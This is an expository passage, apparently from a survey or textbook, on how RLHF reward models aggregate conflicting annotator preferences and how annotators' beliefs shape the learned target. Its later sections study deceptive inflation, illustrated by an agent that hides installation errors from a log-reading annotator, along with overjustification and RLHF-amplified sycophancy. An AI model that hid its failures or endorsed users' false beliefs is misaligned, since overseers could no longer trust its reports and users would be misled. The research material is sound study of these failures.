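The results on best-of-$N$ data assume one judge with one ranking. Most preference data sets pool labels from many people, who often want different things from an answer. The reward model still gives each response a single score, so fitting it combines their conflicting preferences by some rule, even if the developers never chose one.

### Hidden context

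*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for any information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive as input. Its example is a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, and some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college. The hidden context is the customer's income, which affects the label but is not part of the reward model's input, which contains only the prompt and the response.

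To put this formally, let $u(a,z)$ be the value of response $a$ in hidden context $z$. An annotator in context $z$ picks the response with the higher value. The label probability is then an average over contexts, with ties counting one half:

$$\omega(a \succ b)=\Pr_{z}\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big].$$

Suppose that 80% of the customers have high incomes and value the answer about the grant 1 point less than the alternative, while the other 20% value it 20 points more. On average, the answer is worth 3.2 points more, but it wins only 20% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it 1.39 lower. The labels would be the same if the 20% valued it 2 or 2,000 points more.

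Annotators' identity is only one kind of hidden context. Labels might also depend on the day of the week, or on instructions the reward model never sees. HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, mixes comparisons in which annotators judged helpfulness with ones in which they judged harmlessness. Random errors of judgement also count as hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers nearly always train reward models with some hidden context.

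### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Bradley–Terry training combines annotators' preferences in a way closely related to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count.

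The proof considers one prompt and unlimited data, and it lets every response have its own freely adjustable score. Both responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution $D$. We have already seen that, at the lowest loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here that condition becomes

$$\mathbb E_{b\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big]=\mathbb E_{b\sim D}\big[\omega(a\succ b)\big]=\text{Borda}(a),$$

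where a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie. Now define $f(t)=\mathbb E_{b\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(b))]$, the predicted win rate of a response with score $t$. The condition says that $f(r(a))=\text{Borda}(a)$ for every response $a$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so is $f$, and it is the same function for all responses. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

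The mathematics is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's rule in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

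The theorem requires every response to be compared with the same mix of other responses. If some pairs come up much more often than others, the order can change, as it did for $u$, $v$ and $w$ when annotators compared one pair ten times as often. The theorem also requires that the model can score each response independently, because its result can fail when the hypothesis class is restricted.

The rule can overturn a majority, as it did for $u$, $v$ and $w$. A simpler example shows the cause. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare every pair equally often and always pick the response they rank higher. A then wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. With C's score set to zero, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so B scores higher even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

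| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B. B leads because it beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. If the developers removed C from the data, A would score 0.41 higher than B, even though no annotator's opinion of either had changed. The model would then correctly predict that 60% of annotators choose A over B.

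### Borda count and expected utility

The expected utility of a response is its average value over the hidden contexts, which many people would consider a natural meaning for a single score. If annotators could report the values $u(a,z)$ as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression on those ratings would recover the averages. Comparisons lead to a different quantity. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that

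$$\text{Borda}(a)=\mathbb E_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

where $F_z(x)$ is the share of responses that an annotator in context $z$ values below $x$, with ties counting one half. The Borda count thus replaces each value with its percentile among that annotator's own values before averaging. As with best-of-$N$ data, only the order of an annotator's values matters, not the distances between them.

The two measures give the same order if the annotators' deviations from the average value are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, with some spread around zero. Random fluctuations in judgement may come close to this. The grant example violates the condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other advice.

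In the A/B/C example, the labels are compatible with opposite conclusions about expected utility.

| | Value to the 60% (A, B, C) | Value to the 40% (A, B, C) | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Population 2 | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6 | 1.4 |

Both populations produce the same labels, and hence the same reward model. That model puts B first, which is right for the first population but badly wrong for the second. In the second population, every majority agrees with the order of the averages, yet the Borda count does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that agreement between majorities and averages does not guarantee that the Borda count will agree too. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

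Their annotators always choose the response they value more, so their labels contain no information about how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a strong preference chooses more consistently than one with a weak preference, so a single person's labels do contain this information. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that pooled labels can fail to determine the average strength of preference, even with only two annotators and two responses. If both annotators choose $a$ over $b$ 60% of the time, each has a score gap of 0.41. If one chooses $a$ 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the pooled probability is still 60%, but their gaps are 6.91 and −1.38, which average 2.76. As the first annotator approaches certainty, with the pooled probability held at 60%, the average gap grows without limit. Any estimate based on the pooled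 labels can therefore be arbitrarily far from the average reward.

### Broadly acceptable or bland

The Borda count's failure to recover expected utility is a flaw only if we want expected utility. Adding up people's utilities assumes that 10 points mean the same for one person as for another, and it can let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

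Halpern and colleagues report the classic defence of Borda's rule, that it favours breadth of support. A response gets a high count by comparing well with many alternatives, and a response that part of the population ranks last loses every comparison those people make. In the example, A is the worst response for 40% of the annotators, while B is the worst for none. A general-purpose assistant has to give some answer to both kinds of people, so B looks like a reasonable compromise.

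The standard objection is that the same arithmetic favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. In Population 2, for example, B wins even though it is worth almost nothing to anybody. Rankings alone cannot distinguish a good compromise from an answer that only avoids last place. The Borda count also does not protect the low-income students, because with only two responses it is the same as a majority vote.

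Training can turn a slightly higher score for the compromise into a policy that almost always writes it. In the example, the compromise B scores 0.31 higher than A. If the reference policy writes both equally often and the penalty strength $\tau$ is 1, the trained policy writes B about 1.4 times as often as A. With $\tau=0.1$, it writes B about 21 times as often, although most annotators would have chosen A.

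### Near-duplicates, majority votes and strategic labels

The Borda count averages over rivals, so it depends on which rivals are in the data. Both groups in the example rank C directly below B, as they might if C were a clumsier wording of B. Adding C moves B from second place to first.

Language models tend to express a few substantive answers in many slightly different ways, and the number of paraphrases of each answer in the data can change which response has the highest Borda count. Suppose that annotators choose between a response and its paraphrase at random and treat the two alike in every other comparison. Adding one paraphrase of C to the data raises B's count from 0.7 to 0.8 and leaves A's at 0.6. Adding three paraphrases of A instead lowers A's count to 0.54 and B's to 0.52, so A comes first.

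Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training, with a small penalty on large scores, is not robust to near-duplicates, and they propose a weighted version that is. Each response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Its weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and the weighted version multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights. If the space is a unit square with responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9,1) gives the original and its copy a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone.

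Procaccia and colleagues compared standard training with the weighted version on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that featured romance had the highest average score on the original data, but descriptions that featured art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted version, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is in practice. The weighted version also needs a measure of similarity between texts. Halpern and colleagues note that developers no longer have to find duplicates, but they have to decide which texts count as similar.

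Developers can also change the aggregation rule without noticing. When several annotators label the same pair, many keep only the majority's choice and treat the minority as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley–Terry training on such labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A moves to the top. This restores the majority's favourite, but it makes a 60–40 split count as much as unanimity. In the grant example, the labels go from 80% against the grant to 100%, which removes the preferences of the students who need it.

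Annotators can also gain by lying. Borda's rule is well known in voting theory to reward misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem. Suppose that the 60% who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B. The Borda counts become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A wins. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of this group lied. The liars don't have to misstate their opinion of A, so checking the comparisons that involve A would reveal nothing unusual.

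This result concerns incentives, and Siththaranjan and colleagues do not report any annotators who acted on them. To do so, an annotator would need some idea of how others will vote and which responses are close rivals. A paid annotator who sees unrelated pairs has little of this information and little reason to care about the outcome. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have both the information and the motive.

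### Learning a distribution of scores

If a single number conceals disagreement, one remedy is to learn more than one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a whole distribution of scores, intended to match the range of values across hidden contexts. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

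$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, which they call categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution here indicates disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it can remain wide however many labels the developers collect.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, with Llama-2-7B as the base model. They first found that the context in this data set was barely hidden, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. Models trained on the combined data could therefore predict from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, its labels matched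 theirs 63% of the time, which the researchers describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project.

The next test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test comparisons in which the model's ranking matches the human label. The risk-averse versions score each response by the first percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

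| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

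Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When responses were ranked by mean score, both distributional models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the percentile rule, which penalises responses whose value depends strongly on the standard applied, such as a harmful but detailed answer that does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. In the best case, the number of failures fell from 47 pairs to 25, while helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points. The experiment measured only how reward models rank ready-made responses and did not include training a chatbot on the new scores.

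The distributions also helped detect hidden context. The researchers computed how much of the variation in scores the text explains. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and only 0.53 with both. A low value gives a developer reason to look for a missing variable.

Risk aversion suits the jailbreak case because the designers would rather reject a response that is bad by either standard. It suits the grant example less well because people disagree about the answer that mentions the grant, and a rule that penalises disagreement can lower that answer's score even further.

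### Separate rewards for separate people

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a distribution for each response does not record who holds which view. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and each step is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half. If the same people like both steps, those people get 2 and the rest get 0. If each half likes a different step, everyone gets 1. The distribution for each step is the same in both cases, so the model cannot distinguish the unfair plan from the fair one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this does not matter when a chatbot's responses are judged one at a time, but it does in tasks with several steps.

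They propose learning a set of complete reward functions, one for each hidden group, without being told who belongs to which group. Their algorithm starts with many random candidates and goes through the preference labels in random order. At each label, it keeps only the candidates that rank the pair correctly, or all of them if none does. Earlier labels therefore take priority over later ones that contradict them. Repeating this with new orders, and making small random changes to the remaining candidates, produces candidates that satisfy different compatible subsets of the labels.

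Halpern and colleagues describe a similar 2025 method, by four of the survey's authors, that fits a small collection of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed label probabilities. Two reward functions suffice in the A/B/C example: one ranks the responses A, B, C and has weight 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has weight 0.4. Together they reproduce all three preference probabilities, which no single set of scores can do. A developer could then show users both A and B, let them choose between two policies, or return A 60% of the time and B 40%.

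Other methods from 2025 and 2026 give every user an individual reward. Nobody can collect enough labels to train a separate network for each person, so these methods share most of the model. In one common design, the reward for user $i$ is a weighted sum of components that all users have in common,

$$r_i(q,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(q,a),$$

and a handful of labels from the user is enough to estimate the $K$ weights. Other designs infer a short numerical description of the user and feed it to the model. In either case, the user's identity is no longer hidden context, so the model can recommend the grant to the students who want to hear about it. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that personal rewards could narrow what people read and reinforce the opinions they already have. Personal rewards are also no help when everybody must receive the same answer, as with a public notice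 or a shared rule about which requests to refuse.

### How much welfare a single policy can lose

A single policy that has to serve everyone may lose average utility because its developers saw only comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with distortion, a concept from voting theory. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With $\beta=5$, a user who values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0 chooses $x$ 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

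Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that $\beta=5$, and 1% of users value $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0. The other 99% value $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 0.004. The few enthusiasts nearly always choose $x$, and the rest choose $y$ very slightly more than half the time, so the pooled labels split 50–50. The average utility of $x$ is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of $y$. If $x$ and $y$ swapped places, the labels would still split 50–50, so a learner has no way to tell which response is better. When each user contributes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method, including those that randomise, has a distortion of at least

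$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is also about 2.5 for $\beta=5$.

Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, it selects the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then between roughly $\beta$ and a constant times $\beta^2$ when $\beta$ is large. When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, no bound in terms of $\beta$ holds.

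Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that uses no scores, achieves the optimal rate of about $\beta/2$ in all these settings. It looks for a policy whose responses do at least as well in head-to-head comparisons as those of any other permitted policy. In the A/B/C example it always returns A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. A is the better choice for Population 2 but the worse one for Population 1, so an optimal worst case does not guarantee a good result for every population. The bounds also treat each prompt separately and describe the least favourable populations, which may be rare, so they do not show that deployed RLHF systems lose anything like this much.

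More labels of the same kind would not remove the loss, but recording who gave each label might. Imagine one population that is indifferent between two responses and another that is split evenly into two camps with strong opposite preferences. With one label per person, both populations give a 50–50 split. If each person judged the pair twice, with independent errors, the indifferent people would repeat their answer about half the time, while people in the two camps would almost always repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers which show that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, under some conditions on the form of the rewards. Developers could then optimise the average, or an objective that gives more weight to the worst-off. But the learner has to use the fact that the same person gave both answers. Gölz and colleagues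 show that their lower bound still applies when each user gives several comparisons to RLHF or Nash learning, both of which pool the labels without regard to who gave them.

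## How do annotators' judgement and knowledge shape the target?

Even an annotator with fixed values can label the same pair differently depending on what she compares, how much of the behaviour she can see, and what she expects the system to do next. These factors affect the label probabilities and therefore the function that training recovers.

### Rewards collected or decisions made

The effect is easiest to see in tasks with several steps, such as driving. An annotator watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how the annotator chooses.

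In the usual account, she adds up the rewards inside each segment. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a segment $\xi$, the total $G(\xi)=\sum_t r_t$ is its partial return, and

$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(G(\xi_1)-G(\xi_2)\big).$$

Knox and colleagues propose that she instead judges how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ onward if the agent does everything right, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same total if it first takes action $a$. The regret of a segment and the resulting choice probability are

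$$\text{regret}(\xi)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2)-\text{regret}(\xi_1)\big).$$

When transitions are deterministic, the intermediate terms cancel, and regret equals $V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[G(\xi)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$. Unlike partial return, regret includes the value of the state where the segment ends.

Suppose that a delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, which is 5 steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so an annotator who compares partial returns is equally likely to choose either. The regrets are $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so an annotator who compares regrets chooses the segment that moves towards the goal 98% of the time, even though the rewards are the same for both annotators.

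Knox and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs 2 points and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000, so buying one loses 1 point on average. An annotator compares a segment in which somebody buys a ticket and wins with one in which nobody buys. The partial returns are 998 and 0, so an annotator who compares them will almost certainly prefer the purchase. The regret of buying is 1 whether or not the ticket wins, and the regret of not buying is 0, so an annotator who compares regrets rejects the purchase 73% of the time. Either judgement is reasonable, because buying was a bad decision that had a good outcome.

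A learner that assumes the wrong way of judging can still fit the labels perfectly. The regret formula is the partial-return formula with each reward $r_t$ replaced by the advantage, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$. If annotators compare regrets but the learner assumes they compare partial returns, one perfect fit gives the robot 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, although the true reward is −1 for both. The learned scores work well while the goal stays in place. If the goal moves, the true rewards still apply, but a robot following the learned scores goes to the old location.

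To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and a move on ordinary road cost $1. Because the workers learned these rewards before labelling, the researchers could calculate what the partial-return and regret models each predicted. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people. The average logistic loss on these labels was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model. The two models' losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the workers' actual choices. The regret model therefore describes these workers better, but leaves most of the variation in their choices unexplained.

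With about 90 labels or fewer, assuming regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to it. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, and without those pairs that model produced policies worse than random movement. However, the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible in tasks they don't know well.

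For a single chatbot reply, the two accounts usually coincide. If both segments start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and finish the task, the $V^*$ terms cancel and only the partial returns remain. The choice between the accounts matters for long conversations and agents that act over many steps.

### Instructing annotators

Developers can also keep the learner's assumption about how people judge and try to get annotators to match it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in similar grid games, again after teaching people the rewards. They tried showing people each segment's partial return or regret, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements based on partial return, they asked which path "has better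 immediate outcomes", and to encourage judgements based on regret, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making".

| Intervention | Intended way of judging | People in the group | Significant shift in labels? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
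| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in another game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, but small | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 | No | Yes |

Displaying the numbers had a clear effect but has no practical use, because anyone who could calculate them would already know the rewards. The evidence for the practical methods comes from groups of 9 or 10 people, and the significance tests compare individual labels, many from the same person, so the results may be less certain than they look. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better learned rewards, but in their own results, people trained to use partial return did use it, and the rewards learned from their labels were worse than those learned from untrained people's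 labels. The researchers attribute this to information that even correct partial-return labels lack.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to take into account lucky outcomes and the position at the end of the segment. Instead, the labels moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

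Annotators may also change their answers because they believe a system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people did this, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. Such annotators are choosing what to teach, and a sensible choice depends on what the system can do.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the segment ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this with whatever the annotator expects. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that she imagines the trained agent will follow, and $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ the expected gain from taking action $a$ once and following $\pi_b$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi_b$ throughout. Leaving out a scale factor and a discount on later rewards, their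 model is

$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1}A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\xi_2}A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

In an example adapted from their paper, a safe route earns 0 points, and a risky route leads to a junction where one turn earns 10 points and the other loses 10. An annotator who expects the agent to turn correctly 90% of the time values the risky route at 8 and nearly always prefers it. If the trained agent turns correctly only 40% of the time, the route is worth −2. Her labels then teach the agent to take a route that loses points on average, even though she knows the rewards exactly.

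Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can achieve with the given pairs. An annotator might need to know the learning algorithm to hold this belief. They also bound the loss that a mistake can cause, assuming error-free labels on single steps and a policy that follows all of them. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous one's, the policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times the original mistake when $\gamma=0.9$.

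They then simulated four agents on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs worth −200. Each agent acted at random a fixed share of the time, and simulated annotators assumed a share that was sometimes wrong. Labels based on the correct share gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent that acted at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with the correct share and −8.45 when annotators assumed a flawless agent. The agent that acted at random 10% of the time did better when annotators assumed it was flawless (3.11 compared with 1.47).

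Finally, the researchers tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their labels. Participants compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

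People's written comments showed that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car's skills. But a crash can also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an agent's known limits and showing them its recent behaviour during training. If annotators adjust their labels to the agent's skill, labels collected for a weak agent will make a later, stronger one too cautious.

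### What annotators cannot see

Annotators can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which human evaluators trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only between the camera and the ball.

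Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training recovers in such cases. The agent produces a full history $\xi$ with true value $G(\xi)$, but the annotator sees only an observation $O(\xi)$. From it she forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each history $\xi'$ that might lie behind the observation. If she compares expected values under that belief, standard training with unlimited labels recovers, up to a constant,

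$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}B\big(\xi'\mid O(\xi)\big)\,G(\xi').$$

This is the value the history appears to have. The main example is an agent that installs CUDA, a software package, and may add a command that hides error messages. The annotator reads only the log. In the illustrative numbers below, she believes that an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 20% and no attempt with probability 80%.

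| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −1.2 |
| No attempt | 0 | Nothing | −1.2 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an ordinary attempt averages 1 in both true and apparent value. An attempt with hidden errors has a true value of 0 but an apparent value of 2.4. The trained agent therefore hides its errors, even though the annotator dislikes hidden errors more than visible ones. The agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only if the annotator suspects a hidden failure behind at least two-thirds of empty logs.

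Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. Compared with a reference policy, the agent looks better because it increases the annotator's average overestimate, $E^+$. They also define the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent reduces her average underestimate, $E^-$, but lowers the true value in doing so. Suppose that an installation always succeeds and is worth 6 points, that its log is empty by default, and that having to read a detailed log takes away 1 point. If the annotator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent did nothing, a quiet installation appears to be worth 3 points. A detailed one appears to be worth 5, so the agent learns to write detailed logs even though she would be better off without them.

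The problem remains even if the annotator trusts empty logs more. If she thinks an empty log means success 90% of the time, it appears to be worth 5.4, and the agent can get that value by installing nothing.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the two standards select different policies. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one. By definition,

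$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-.$$

A policy that is best by appearances but not truly best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than one that is truly best but not best by appearances, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. Either $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that each history always produces the same observation. It does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, because the result follows from maximising the learned values.

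If developers knew what annotators believed, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues gave the learner a model of the annotator's beliefs and tested it on four simulated cases in which standard training failed. The corrected learner found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different values would have produced the same labels, so even the right belief model was not enough. They also prove that when the labels determine the values, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

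No real annotator has a probability for every possible history, however. Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". If $R_k$ is how much the person values feature $k$, $\lambda_k(\xi)$ is how far it is really present and $\epsilon_k(\xi)$ how far she believes it is, then

$$G(\xi)=\sum_k\lambda_k(\xi)R_k,\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)=\sum_k\epsilon_k(\xi)R_k.$$

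Suppose an annotator values a grasp at 10 points and wrongly believes she has seen one, when the hand was only held in front of the ball. A standard learner gives the 10 points to holding the hand there, while a learner that accounts for her belief gives them to grasping. The same formula covers a person who sees everything but cannot evaluate it, such as a reader who can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might supply the features, since nobody can list the concepts people use, but their purely theoretical paper does not test this.

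### Labels that favour agreement

Annotators sometimes have all the relevant information and still prefer the worse answer. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what a user believes, even when the belief is false. Many researchers suspect that preference labels encourage it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition under which they do.

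Consider a prompt $q$ in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $a_1$ stand for a response that endorses the belief and $a_0$ for one that corrects it, each drawn from the model's own responses of that kind. For Bradley–Terry training, the bias statistic is the average log odds that annotators choose the endorsement:

$$B(q)=\mathbb E_{a_1,a_0}\left[\log\frac{\omega(a_1\succ a_0\mid q)}{\omega(a_0\succ a_1\mid q)}\right].$$

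If exact scores exist, each log odds equals the score gap $r(q,a_1)-r(q,a_0)$. The average gap is the average score of endorsements minus the average score of corrections. With unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, the reward model therefore gives endorsements a higher average score than corrections exactly when $B(q)$ is positive.

The statistic can be negative even when endorsements win most comparisons. Suppose an endorsement wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections and 1% of the time against a tenth. Its overall win rate is 54%, but its log odds are 0.41 against each of the nine and −4.60 against the tenth. The average log odds are about −0.09 because the annotators' strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs their slight preference for the endorsement over the other nine.

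Shapira and colleagues show that when exact scores don't exist, the average score gap is at least $B(q)-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error in predicting how often endorsements beat corrections, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$ and an average error of 5 percentage points, the bias $B(q)$ must exceed 0.56, roughly the log odds of a 64% win rate, to guarantee that the reward favours endorsement.

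Training the policy then amplifies the gap, as it did with the compromise answer. If 30% of the reference policy's responses endorse the false belief, and annotators choose any endorsement over any correction 60% of the time, the share of endorsements rises to 39% after training with $\tau=1$ and to 96% with $\tau=0.1$. When scores vary within each kind of response, the result of strong optimisation depends less on the average score of each kind and more on whether the few highest-scoring responses are endorsements or corrections.

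To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, which suggests that the bias is common but not universal.

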